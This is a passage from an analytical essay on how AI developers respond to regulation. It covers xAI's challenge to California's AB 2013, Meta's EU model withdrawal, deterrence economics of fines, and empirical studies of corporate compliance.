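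The list is not exhaustive, and AB2013 does not define how much detail a high-level summary needs. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) reports that by January 2026 the Attorney General had issued no guidance on this and had not enforced the law against anyone.

xAI sued the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, in federal court on 29 December 2025. This was a pre-enforcement challenge, a lawsuit against a rule brought before the regulator has punished anyone under it. The next day xAI posted a limited summary of its training data, which it described as high-level and as revealing no trade secrets, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026). The summary takes up two pages of xAI's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, as Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) points out. It names broad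 groups such as public internet data and third-party material, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries without suing. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is a few short paragraphs long and lists public data, data from partners, material from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. The datasets contain "trillions of tokens" (words and word fragments) and may include copyrighted material and personal information. OpenAI began collecting data in about 2018 and first used its datasets in 2021.

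Anthropic's summary is longer and goes through the topics one by one. It mentions a web crawler, commercial arrangements with third parties, and personal information that is present "incidentally". The law firm Goodwin compared the two postings in *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) and found that neither identifies a specific dataset. Goodwin thought many other developers had been waiting to see what these companies would post.

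Johnston argues in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* that Anthropic did not meet even the letter of the law. Anthropic put the size of its datasets at "billions of tokens", although Meta had trained a model on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, so the true figure is probably thousands of times higher. Anthropic's summary does not include the dates when the datasets were first used. Anthropic refers readers to documents about each model for the data collection period, but Johnston found no collection period in the document for Claude Opus 4.7. He calls the industry's response "malicious compliance".

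These missing answers are Johnston's best evidence. He also reports that a detection tool classed the whole text as AI-generated, but this is weaker evidence because a company can check a machine-written document carefully. He nevertheless considers Anthropic's summary the longest of the three and in many respects the most detailed, and finds xAI's and OpenAI's similarly vague. The company that sued had posted much the same thing as the two that did not.

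### xAI's claims and the ruling

xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would have suspended enforcement against it while the case continued. It made three constitutional claims:

- AB 2013 takes its property without compensation by forcing it to reveal trade secrets, contrary to the Fifth Amendment.
- The law compels it to speak, contrary to the First Amendment.
- The law is too vague for a developer to know what it must publish.

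The claims are in tension, because if nobody can tell what the law requires, it is hard to be sure that it requires disclosing trade secrets. But lawyers often plead alternatives like these, and a company can sincerely worry that an official will later read a vague duty strictly.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026, but he accepted that xAI had standing, the right to bring the case. California had argued that xAI lacked standing, but the state would not rule out enforcement. PPC Land reports that Bernal found xAI's "partial compliance" and its evident wish to disclose no more put it at real risk of enforcement. The thin posting therefore helped xAI get its case heard.

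Information is a trade secret only if its value comes from others not knowing it and its owner has taken steps to protect it. xAI's property claim failed at this stage because it argued that differences between companies' datasets matter in general, but did not allege that xAI's own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive.

The speech claim came closest to succeeding. xAI wanted strict scrutiny, under which California would have to show that the law was closely fitted to a compelling interest. Few laws pass that test. Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between products, so he applied an intermediate test. Under that test, a law must directly advance a substantial public interest and go no further than necessary. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely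 Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces his reasoning. He found it implausible that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries, but he allowed that later evidence might show they were of limited use or that the law went too far. He found that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning, which was not enough for an injunction.

On vagueness, Bernal noted that xAI had used the supposedly unclear word "dataset" throughout its own complaint, and that a list of topics can give fair warning without being exhaustive. He did not decide whether the law distinguishes data used in "training" from data used in "development".

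xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, as case No. 26-1591. According to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), the company, which now goes by SpaceXAI, filed its opening brief on 15 May. California replied in July that consumer information of this kind is ["classic commercial speech"]. In September xAI argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect.

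The judges heard the case on 18 November and appeared sceptical of xAI's challenge, citing recent decisions that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate (Atkins 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). But one judge, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision by 28 November, Popular AI reports. Bernal has paused the rest of the case, and the duty to publish remains in force.

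The appeal concerns only the injunction, but the judges' reasoning could affect laws that have nothing to do with training data. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that a broad ruling that strict scrutiny applies could also endanger SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

### Classifying xAI's response

xAI did not withdraw from California, and it concealed nothing about its position, since it told a court that the law required more than it had posted. The remaining question is whether the posting matches the words of the law. On xAI's reading it does not, so the company is openly refusing to publish the rest. California says on appeal that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a trade secret it would have to publish. If so, the posting might satisfy the letter of the law, and it would then be creative compliance,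 because it tells a reader very little about what went into Grok, xAI's chatbot.

Creative compliance is probably the better description of what xAI has posted, but it fits OpenAI's summary about as well, and all three companies have the same commercial reason to keep their datasets secret. xAI's rejection of the law therefore explains its lawsuit better than it explains why its summary is thin. In Braithwaite's terms, xAI shows resistance and perhaps game-playing, but the public record is not enough to determine how much of each.

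The Attorney General could settle part of the legal question by saying how much detail is enough. Sokhansanj points out that if the state accepts the OpenAI and Anthropic summaries, xAI will find it much harder to argue that compliance destroys trade secrets. xAI would then have to show why its summary must reveal more than theirs. If the state rejects all three, many developers will have broken the law since January, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which never objected to it in court.

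The posting appeared two days before the law took effect, so the law very likely caused it. It is less clear that a penalty did, because AB 2013 has no penalty clause and a company about to ask a judge for help has its own reasons to look cooperative.

xAI's conduct in Europe gives a rough comparison. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), dated 8 July, follows a template that the Commission designed for the AI Act. xAI ticked the boxes for more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images. It also named its web crawler and gave January 2024 to June 2026 as the crawling period. In California, according to another alert by Goodwin (2026), it had argued that the number of tokens was a trade secret, as was any source "beyond the Internet writ large".

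xAI's disclosure is less of a reversal than it seems. Maynard notes in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* that the top size band has no upper limit and also contains a small open model with three billion parameters, so selecting it reveals little. The template required a summary of the most relevant domain names, but xAI listed kinds of website without naming any.

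xAI may have filed in the EU without suing because the fines there are larger, and the Commission was due to gain the power to impose them less than a month later. It may equally have done so because the EU's template showed how little it needed to file. California has neither a fixed form nor a stated penalty, so comparing the two cases cannot separate the effect of the fines from that of the template.

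### Meta's multimodal models in Europe

Meta's decision to keep an AI model out of the European Union is an example of withdrawal. In June 2024 Meta paused a plan to train its models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts, after the Irish data protection regulator asked it to. In July it told Axios that it would not release its next multimodal Llama model, which could handle both images and text, in the EU because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". The rule at issue was the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, not the AI Act. When Meta released the Llama 3.2 models that September, it used the licence to withhold the multimodal ones from people and companies based in the EU, but the text-only models remained available.

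Meta still planned to offer the model it withheld from the EU in Britain, whose privacy law is almost the same. Its objection was therefore to how EU regulators might apply the law, or to not knowing how they would, and hardly to the law's text. Withholding the model was lawful, so regulators had nothing to fine. Withholding it also put pressure on the EU while Meta was publicly campaigning for clearer and lighter rules, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the decision was caution and how much was bargaining.

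In April 2025 Meta announced that it would train on European adults' public posts after all, citing an opinion from the EU's data protection authorities that it said supported its approach. The licence for Llama 4, released the same month, still excluded the EU. But Maynard's July 2026 comparison of EU training summaries includes one from Meta for Muse Spark, a model trained on text, images, audio and video. Developers file these summaries for models they place on the EU market, so Meta has apparently resumed offering multimodal models there.

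The regulators had obtained the pause in training by requesting it, before any fine. The withdrawal of the model was a separate loss to European users and did not improve their privacy. Under the definition above, the pause may count as compliance, though it is not clear that a penalty compelled it. The withdrawal does not count as compliance.

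## When a penalty outweighs the cost of obeying

Kagan and Scholz's "amoral calculator" is a company that compares the expected penalty for breaking a rule with the cost of complying. A developer that rejects a rule on principle is a different kind of company, but it still has to decide how much it is willing to pay to act on that principle, and it can use the same comparison to estimate how much more disobeying would cost than complying.

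### The calculator's rule

The rule comes from the economist Gary Becker, who assumed in the essay *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and money. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits.

To apply this to a company, let V be the profit it would make if it ignored a rule and nobody punished it. C is the compliance cost, F is the size of the fine and p is the chance that the regulator imposes it. Obeying leaves the company with V − C. Disobeying leaves it with V − F if the fine comes and V if it does not, which averages out at p × (V − F) + (1 − p) × V, or V − p × F. Obeying is therefore better when

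C < p × F

The right-hand side is the expected penalty. V has dropped out, so a rich company and a poor one would make the same choice if they had the same C, p and F.

A hypothetical company with a turnover of €30 billion would face a fine of at most €900 million under the EU's 3% ceiling. If it puts the chance of that fine at 10%, the expected penalty is €90 million, and it will obey a rule that costs €50 million. But the Commission need not impose the maximum. If the company expected a fine of €300 million instead, at the same 10% chance, the expected penalty would be €30 million and the rule would no longer be worth obeying.

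The 10% is the product of the chances that the AI Office notices the breach, pursues the case to a decision, and wins if the company appeals. Chances of 50%, 40% and 50%, for example, would give 10%. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and cites a Pour Demain report that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A company that reads about such shortages will probably lower its estimate of p.

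If a company refuses openly, the AI Office will notice. In this example, that doubles the chance of a fine to 20% and the expected penalty to €180 million. If complying with a duty costs €100 million, obeying is cheaper than refusing openly, but hiding the breach is cheaper still, with an expected penalty of €90 million. A fine can therefore push a company from open refusal into concealment, which is worse for the regulator. The regulator can counter this by fining concealment more heavily, and some breaches, such as refusing to hand over model weights, cannot be hidden.

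Becker's own version allows for attitudes to risk. A 1% chance of a €900 million fine and a 90% chance of a €10 million fine both have an expected cost of €9 million, but a cautious board would fear the €900 million fine more. Rare, enormous fines are also cheaper for a regulator, because catching more offenders takes more inspectors and lawyers than raising the fine does. The EU caps its fines, so once the Commission is threatening the maximum, it can strengthen the threat only by raising p, the probability of a fine.

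### Fines that come late, and fines that are too small

A fine costs a company less if it is due in four years than if it is due now, because the company can use the money in the meantime. At a discount rate of 10% a year, €90 million due in four years is worth about €61 million today. The delay raises the break-even p, the probability of a fine at which a €50 million duty becomes worth obeying, from 5.6% to 8.1%. An appeal that delays payment therefore benefits the company even if it loses, unless it has to pay interest.

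Fast growth can cancel this effect. The EU ceiling is a percentage of turnover in the preceding financial year. If that means the year before the decision, the ceiling for a company whose sales grow by 10% a year will rise just fast enough to offset the discount. Several AI developers have been growing much faster.

California's penalty fails this test even if it is imposed immediately. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, so a developer would save money by committing one violation of a duty that costs $5 million to obey, even if the Attorney General were certain to punish it. A large developer that published no frontier AI framework and skipped four quarterly risk summaries might be liable for five violations, but five maximum penalties would only equal the $5 million cost of obeying. If developers still comply with expensive parts of SB 53, the statutory penalty is probably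 not the reason.

### What the fine leaves out

A fuller version of the rule adds the other things that a company loses by disobeying:

C < p × D × F + M + R + L

D is the discount for delay. M is the profit the company expects to lose if the regulator keeps its model off the market. R is the expected damage to the company's reputation, and L is its sense of obligation to obey, expressed in money.

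Reputation can matter as much as the fine. In the survey behind London Economics' *The impact of competition interventions on compliance and deterrence* (2011), more than 500 large companies and 300 smaller ones ranked reputational damage and criminal sanctions as the most important reasons to comply with competition law, closely followed by financial penalties. But the companies were thinking of offences that few people would defend. A developer that defies a rule its customers also dislike may lose no reputation, and R is negative if defiance wins it admirers.

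Becker's model can also include L. Besides p and F, it has a variable for everything else that affects the number of offences, and he mentions law-abidingness as one component. The law professor Robert Cooter made the idea more exact in *Expressive Law and Economics* (1998), which says that people have internalised a norm if they will pay a net price to uphold it. The net price is what they give up, less any advantage they gain, such as a reputation for honesty or an injury to a competitor. Subtracting these advantages is important because they already appear in R or reduce C.

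L is positive for a company that accepts a rule as legitimate. For a company that rejects the rule, L can be zero, which means it obeys only if the other terms are large enough. L is negative if the company would give up money to avoid submitting. The table shows how the terms change the break-even chance of a fine for the €30 billion company, assuming a duty that costs €50 million to obey and the maximum €900 million fine.

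| Situation (all figures invented) | Chance of a fine needed to make obeying worthwhile |
|---|---|
| The company pays any fine at once | 5.6% |
| It pays four years later | 8.1% |
| Four years later; it feels an obligation worth €15 million | 5.7% |
| Four years later; it would give up €15 million to avoid obeying | 10.6% |
| Four years later; no felt obligation, but a 5% chance of a three-month ban that would cost €600 million in profit | 3.3% |

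In this example, if the company rejects the rule, the chance of a fine must be nearly twice as high to make it obey, but a likely enough fine would still persuade it. If the company would give up more than about €565 million to avoid obeying, no fine within the ceiling would be enough, even if it were certain to come four years later. L is undefined for a founder who refuses to put any price on a principle.

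### The deterrence trap

By the first rule, a regulator needs a fine greater than C divided by p. *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis* (Cooter, 1999) uses the same division to work out damages for fatal accidents. If a $100 precaution lowers the chance of a child's death by one in ten thousand, liability of $1 million makes the precaution just worth taking.

When p is small, this division can produce a fine larger than the company can pay. Coffee (1981) called this problem the deterrence trap in *No Soul to Damn*. If an offence would bring in $1 million and the risk of getting caught is 25%, the fine must be at least $4 million. At a risk of 8% it must be at least $12.5 million, which a company worth $10 million cannot pay. Once the risk falls below 10%, no fine can deter this company from the offence. A regulator can jail an individual who cannot pay, but not a company.

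John Coffee, a law professor, thought the deterrence trap was common because companies can hide most of their offences. Price-fixing tends to come out because it involves many companies, but a safety violation may stay inside one firm, where staff can tell themselves it was a matter of judgement. Much the same is true of a worrying test result at an AI developer. One way out is to raise the probability of detection, p, without hiring inspectors. SB 53 does this by protecting employees who report violations to the Attorney General, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

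A regulator may also hesitate to impose a fine that the company could pay. Heavy fines fall on shareholders who did nothing wrong, and Coffee expected judges to refuse to impose them for that reason. He proposed an "equity fine", paid in newly issued shares instead of cash. This raises the limit on what a company can pay, because the value of its shares reflects future profits as well as the money in the bank. Forty years later he still favoured the idea, although it is meant to hurt shareholders, because deterrence requires that somebody feel the penalty. Cash fines now "seem to produce mainly stock price increases", Coffee (2021) wrote, presumably because investors had feared something worse.

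For the largest AI developers, the legal maximum limits a fine well before their ability to pay does. The €30 billion company could probably survive a fine of several billion euros, but the AI Act stops at €900 million. If the company puts p, its chance of being fined, at 5%, the maximum fine can compel it to obey only duties that cost less than €45 million, or about €31 million if the fine comes four years later. No single fine under the Act could compel it to obey a rule that required it to give up €1 billion in profit.

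### Prices and sanctions

The inequality treats a fine as a charge for disobedience, but many lawyers object that a fine is not a charge. Cooter addressed this objection in his 1984 article "Prices and Sanctions", which the Cato Institute's *Planning Their Way to Poverty* describes. He defined a price as money an authority takes for something it permits, and a sanction as a penalty for something it forbids. A parking meter sets a price and a parking ticket is a sanction, though a driver in a hurry may treat both as prices.

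Prices and sanctions affect behaviour differently. A bit more of something with a price costs a bit more money, so people adjust the amount when the price changes. With a sanction, the cost jumps as soon as someone crosses the legal line. Most sanctions are more than enough to deter most people, so few are close to changing their minds, and a moderately heavier sanction has much less effect than moving the line. If Cooter is right, requiring developers to name the websites behind their training data would change what they publish far more than raising the EU's ceiling on fines from 3% to 4%.

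Cooter also suggested classifying doubtful cases by whether the amount varies with the offender's state of mind, as sanctions usually do, or depends only on the harm, as prices do. By that test the EU fine is a sanction, since the Commission has to find intention or negligence. California's penalty depends on the severity of the violation, which could fit either category, but its purpose is plainly to punish. Still, if complying would cost $5 million and the penalty is capped at $1 million, a company can treat the penalty as a price and pay less by breaking the rule.

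A company that rejects a rule is especially likely to treat a fine as a business expense. Because it does not accept that its conduct is wrong, it sees the fine only as a cost. It might pay and consider the matter closed. This works only as long as the regulator also considers it closed. Paying the fine does not give the company permission to continue if the regulator can impose a second, heavier one or take the product off the market.

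### The day-care experiment

The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found in *A Fine is a Price* (2000) that a small fine can increase the conduct it punishes. In 1998 they studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children after the four o'clock closing time and a teacher had to stay behind. For four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. In the fifth week six centres, chosen at random, introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents more than ten minutes late, while the other four had no fine. For comparison, an hour of babysitting cost 15 to 20 shekels. At the start of the seventeenth week the six centres dropped the fine without explanation, and the researchers kept counting for four more weeks.

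| Average number of late parents per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 (no fine) | Weeks 5–16 (fine in six centres) | Weeks 17–20 (fine removed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled while the fine was in force and stayed high after it ended. The researchers offered two explanations and could not rule out either.

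One explanation is that the fine changed what parents knew. The contract did not specify what would happen to parents who were often late, so those who did not know whether the owner was strict enough to expel their child stayed cautious. Parents inferred from the fine that a few shekels were the worst they had to fear, and removing the fine did not make them fear expulsion again. The other explanation is that the fine changed a norm. Parents had treated the teacher's extra time as a kindness they should not abuse, and after the fine they treated it as a service they could buy.

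If the explanation from norms is right, small fines weaken compliance only among companies that would have obeyed willingly, which may start to treat the fine as the price of breaking the rule. A developer that already rejects the rule has no sense of obligation to lose. What fines reveal about enforcement, however, could affect both kinds of company. The AI Act sets the maximum fines and lets the Commission recall a model, so developers know what the Commission may do but not what it is willing to do. A series of small fines for withholding information might convince them that a recall was unlikely.

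The experiment is limited evidence because parents are not companies, the fine was tiny, and it was not backed by law. Gneezy and Rustichini thought a large enough fine would have reduced lateness, and they noted that many American day-care centres charge late parents a fee that grows with the delay and seem to have few late parents. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the situation to people recruited online and asked how late they would expect to be. The fine reduced expected lateness, and they found no sign of the moral shift that the norm explanation requires. What people say they would do is weaker evidence than what 200 families did, so the original finding is still a reason to be cautious about small fines, though not a strong one.

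### Periodic penalties and market bans

A company that has paid a one-off fine can't recover the money by obeying. Only the threat of another fine can still put pressure on it, and imposing one takes a new case with new findings and perhaps a new appeal. A periodic penalty maintains the pressure because the company owes more for each further day it disobeys. Competition authorities in Europe have imposed such penalties on Microsoft and Apple.

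A developer might face a duty that would cost it €50 million once, and a fine of €1 million for each day it refuses. If it held out for a month and then complied, it would pay €30 million in fines on top of the €50 million. Holding out makes sense only if something, such as a court ruling or a new government, might remove the duty in the meantime. If the developer puts that chance at 20%, holding out is worth 20% of €50 million, or €10 million, which covers ten days of fines. With a one-off fine, it could wait for years without paying more.

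With a periodic penalty, the regulator also doesn't need to know the compliance cost in advance, because the total eventually exceeds any fixed amount. Delay increases what the company owes, whereas it makes a one-off fine cheaper. The regulator has already found the breach when the daily charge begins, so p is close to 1 unless a court suspends the penalty.

A daily fine still has to be high enough to exceed the cost of obeying. At New York's $1,000 a day, fines would take almost 14 years to reach $5 million. If obeying costs money every day, for instance because the company must keep a profitable model off the market, a fine smaller than that daily cost never outweighs it. The deterrence trap can also return, because a fine that has run for two years may reach a total that no judge is willing to enforce.

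A market ban costs a developer more when the banned product is more valuable, whereas the 3% ceiling on fines depends on the whole company's turnover. The ban therefore hurts most when the model is very profitable, which is also when the developer has most to gain from breaking a rule. In the table above, adding a 5% chance of a three-month ban more than halved the chance of a fine that the regulator needed to deter a violation. The threat is weaker against a company with few European customers, which might choose to leave the market anyway. It is also less credible when many people rely on the model, since they would lose access too.

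A ban is legally still an order, so a company that denies the Commission's authority could ignore it and risk the same fine as before. But it would probably need business customers and cloud providers in Europe to ignore the ban too, and they have their own reasons to obey it.

### Whether companies calculate

Many scholars think this approach misdescribes companies. Parker and Nielsen (2011), in *Deterrence and the Impact of Calculative Thinking on Business Compliance*, question the common assumption that higher sanctions automatically produce more obedience. Scholz reports that the size of a safety penalty makes little difference to American workplaces. A proposal on the blog NYU Compliance & Enforcement would abolish the corporate fine and have courts order companies to reform instead.

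Coffee argued that a fine can fail to deter a company because of how its managers make decisions. Managers rarely know the odds of getting caught, and they tend to settle for the first acceptable solution. In role-playing experiments, businesspeople accepted more risk in small groups than alone. Most importantly, the person who breaks the rule is often not the one who would weigh the fine. Coffee imagined a middle manager who can break the law, with a 40% risk that the authorities catch the company, or obey it, with a 50% risk of being fired for missing a profit target. The company would never choose the crime, but the manager might. An engineer who keeps quiet about an incident so that a model can launch on time is in a similar position.

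Becker's theory requires only that people tend to offend less when punishment becomes likelier or heavier, and he had already denied that it assumes perfect knowledge or "lightning-fast calculation". Coffee's manager fits this theory quite well, since the manager also compares risks, and the company's fine is a small part of them. The example does undermine the assumption that the company's costs are also the costs of whoever decides.

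Some companies also write this comparison down. The Reuters reporters Horwitz and Tham obtained internal Meta documents about advertisements for scams on Facebook and Instagram. In the documents, Meta treats regulatory fines as certain and anticipates penalties of up to $1 billion. Another document, from November 2024, lists Meta's revenue from the legally riskier scam advertisements as $3.5 billion every six months, almost certainly more than "the cost of any regulatory settlement". According to the Gulf Times version of the story, the document also records that Meta's leadership decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Meta's spokesman denied that this was company policy. Revenue is not profit, and Meta did not claim that rules against scams were illegitimate. Still, this is the inequality with p set at 1, and the fine is too small to outweigh the cost of obeying.

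The calculation probably describes a developer's decisions best when a few senior people make them with lawyers and finance staff, as they would about access to model weights. It describes incident reporting less well, because the engineers involved may never have heard of the 3% ceiling.

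## What studies of inspected and fined firms have found

If companies weigh expected penalties as Becker assumed, those that face more inspections and heavier fines should break fewer rules. Researchers have tested this at paper mills, chemical plants, building sites and other businesses, mostly in the United States. Most did not ask whether the companies accepted the rules, so their results describe companies in general, including many that would have obeyed anyway.

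### Pooling the studies

*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) was the first systematic attempt to combine this research. It came from the Campbell Collaboration, an international network that publishes reviews of social policy. The researchers searched 41 databases and other sources and found 265 eligible studies. They defined corporate crime as any conduct by a company, or by employees acting for it, that the law forbids and can punish, including price-fixing, toxic spills and minor breaches such as failing to send a regulator a report.

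The team sorted the studies by type of intervention, by whose offending each study measured (individuals, companies, whole areas or other units) and by whether it took a snapshot or followed its subjects over time. Only 19 of the resulting 40 categories contained enough data for a mean effect. Most of the effects pointed towards deterrence but were not statistically significant, so chance could explain them. The table gives the snapshot results for companies, where a positive number means less offending.

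| Intervention | Type of measure | Number of results | Mean effect | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | Group comparison | 5 | 0.02 | Just below 0 to 0.04 |
| Punitive sanctions, such as fines and prosecutions | Group comparison | 5 | 0.20 | −1.10 to 1.50 |
| Punitive sanctions | Correlation | 10 | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections and agency budgets | Group comparison | 8 | 0.87 | 0.44 to 1.30 |
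| Regulatory policy | Correlation | 18 | −0.06 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
| Several interventions together | Correlation | 6 | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

A group comparison measures the difference in offending between, say, inspected and uninspected companies, in standard deviations. A correlation measures how closely offending is related to the amount of enforcement, such as the number of inspections, on a scale from −1 to 1.

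The results for punitive sanctions are too imprecise to show whether fines work. The group comparisons are compatible with either a large deterrent effect or an equally large increase in offending. The correlations are more precise, but a correlation of 0.08 means that differences in punishment account for less than 1% of the differences in offending. Two studies that followed companies over time found slightly more offending after punishment, which could be due to chance.

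Studies with weaker designs tended to find more deterrence. Experiments and studies that controlled for other influences found less, while older studies and those that relied on self-reports found more. Simpson and colleagues had few studies for each comparison, but the pattern suggests that part of the apparent deterrence comes from differences between companies. A well-run company may both take its regulator seriously and break fewer rules.

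*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a smaller analysis by most of the team that wrote the 2014 review, covered 80 effect sizes from 58 studies. It found that regulatory policy was the only single intervention with a significant deterrent effect on companies, though the result varied with the type of study and measure. The 2014 review had concluded almost the reverse, that regulatory policy had a consistent effect only on individuals.

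The two papers disagree less than they appear to. The 2014 review based its conclusion about individuals on two correlations and two studies over time. It also included the eight group comparisons in the table, which show a large and significant effect on companies, although it concluded that the company results were contradictory and not significant. The later paper probably gave more weight to those comparisons, while the 2014 review gave more to the 18 correlations that contradicted them. The difference in samples may also have mattered, since the 2014 review had about twice as many effect sizes.

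The 18 correlations may point the other way because regulators send inspectors to companies they suspect of violations. Inspections are then most frequent where violations are most frequent, which can hide a deterrent effect or even make inspections look harmful. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, found this bias in data on American paper mills. A simple analysis linked inspections with more violations, but the link reversed once they accounted for how regulators choose which mills to visit. Simpson and colleagues offered another explanation, which they called conjecture, that beyond some point more regulation provokes defiance.

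Both analyses found a small, consistent deterrent effect where studies covered several interventions together. The same team later warned, in *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity* (Rorie, Alper and colleagues, 2018), that studies of corporate crime may measure such different things that averaging them breaks an assumption of meta-analysis. An average across insider trading and river pollution is hard to apply to either, so well-designed individual studies are more useful here.

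### Inspections

Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 firms in dangerous California industries that regulators had randomly picked for a safety inspection with 409 similar firms that had not been picked. Injury rates at the inspected firms fell 9.4% relative to the others (95% confidence interval about 2% to 18%), and injury costs fell 26%. The researchers found no loss of jobs or sales.

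*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* examined firms that were randomly selected for inspection. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's review of the study, the researchers did not know which firms had been in the draw but were not selected, so they had to choose comparison firms by matching. The department rated the evidence as moderate.

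The same three researchers later studied a real lottery, which the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used between 2001 and 2010 to decide which of the country's most hazardous workplaces to inspect. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the foundation that supported the research, covers 13,251 workplaces. Selection reduced serious injuries by 3% over the year of the draw and the next three, which fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). The figure is low partly because a fifth of the selected workplaces had no inspection in those years, while about a quarter of the others had one. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates that an actual inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction.

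An inspection can reduce injuries even if it frightens no one, because inspectors point out hazards that managers had missed. This helps the kind of firm Kagan and Scholz called organisationally incompetent. A developer that refuses to let the Commission examine its model weights does so knowingly, so it would respond only to the threat that comes with an inspection. These studies can't separate the effect of that threat from the effect of the information.

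More inspections do not always help. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which an environmental regulator in India doubled the inspection rate at some industrial plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The researchers thought the random visits had gone to the wrong plants, since those visits found fewer extreme polluters than the ones the regulator chose itself. When it used its own judgement, the regulator inspected half the plants less than once a year but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times.

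Duflo and colleagues then built a model of the regulator's choices and estimated that inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as random ones. That figure comes from a simulation, not directly from the experiment. It is consistent with the federal study of American workplaces, in which Johnson and colleagues calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by better choosing which workplaces to inspect.

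The AI Office can decide whom to inspect much more easily because it supervises only a few companies with the most advanced models and knows them all. It is more likely to struggle with poor information about what happens inside each company, a problem that Duflo and colleagues found at Indian plants even when the regulator itself chose which ones to inspect.

### Fines and their neighbours

Specific deterrence is the effect of a company's own punishment on its later behaviour, and general deterrence is the effect of seeing others punished. Earlier research on pollution had measured only specific deterrence, and Shimshack and Ward suspected that it missed most of the effect of punishment.

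One study covered 217 large pulp, paper and paperboard mills in the United States from 1988 to 1996. Each mill had a permit that limited two water pollutants, and it had to report its discharges every month. Regulators found 423 violations but imposed only 24 fines, which ranged from $500 to $600,000 and averaged $48,000.

After a mill was fined, the rate of violations across the state fell by about two-thirds the next year. Almost all of this came from general deterrence. Other mills cut their violations nearly as much as the fined mill, with no detectable extra effect on the one that was fined. The fine's effect on violations was less than half as large in the second year.

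Shimshack and Ward found that issuing a fine mattered more than its size. They estimate that a fine 10% larger would have reduced violations by only about 1% more. They attribute these results to the regulator's reputation. Mills do not know how strict their regulator is, so they judge it by the fines it issues in their state and the violations it leaves unpunished. Formal warnings and orders without a fine had no detectable effect, although regulators issued more of them than fines.

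In a follow-up study, *Enforcement and over-compliance*, Shimshack and Ward found that fines on other plants led many plants already within their limits to cut discharges further. A plant that only wanted to avoid punishment had little need to do this, except to keep a safety margin in case something went wrong.

The two-thirds estimate still needs some caution because it is based on only 24 fines, and a state that starts fining mills may become stricter in other ways at the same time. The mills also reported their own discharges, though Shimshack and Ward found no sign that reports changed when an inspector was present, perhaps because employees who falsified a report risked prison. Only about 1% of monthly readings were violations to begin with, so cutting them by two-thirds affected a small part of what the mills did.

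Publicity can deter companies even when the fine does not change. In 2009 OSHA standardised its practice of issuing press releases about serious workplace violations. Regional offices were to issue one whenever a penalty reached $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions, and OSHA did not announce the cutoff. Workplaces with penalties just below the cutoff were therefore much like those just above it, but only those above it appeared in the press. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) compared what happened around the two groups of workplaces.

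After a press release, violations at other workplaces nearby fell by 73%, according to *Regulation by shaming* (2020), a summary by the journal's publisher, the American Economic Association. Penalties just above and below the cutoff for a press release were nearly the same, so the money cannot explain the difference. Johnson calculated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same reduction. An earlier draft, Johnson (2017), put the number at 40 or more, so the figure depends heavily on the method.

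Compliance improved only where trade unions were strong and workers could use bad publicity to demand safer conditions, so employers seem to have feared their own workers. AI researchers have some of the same leverage because they are expensive to replace and can easily find other work. But this leverage helps the regulator only if the researchers side with it. If they share the company's low opinion of a rule, a press release about a violation may do the company no harm.

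### What managers know about other companies' punishment

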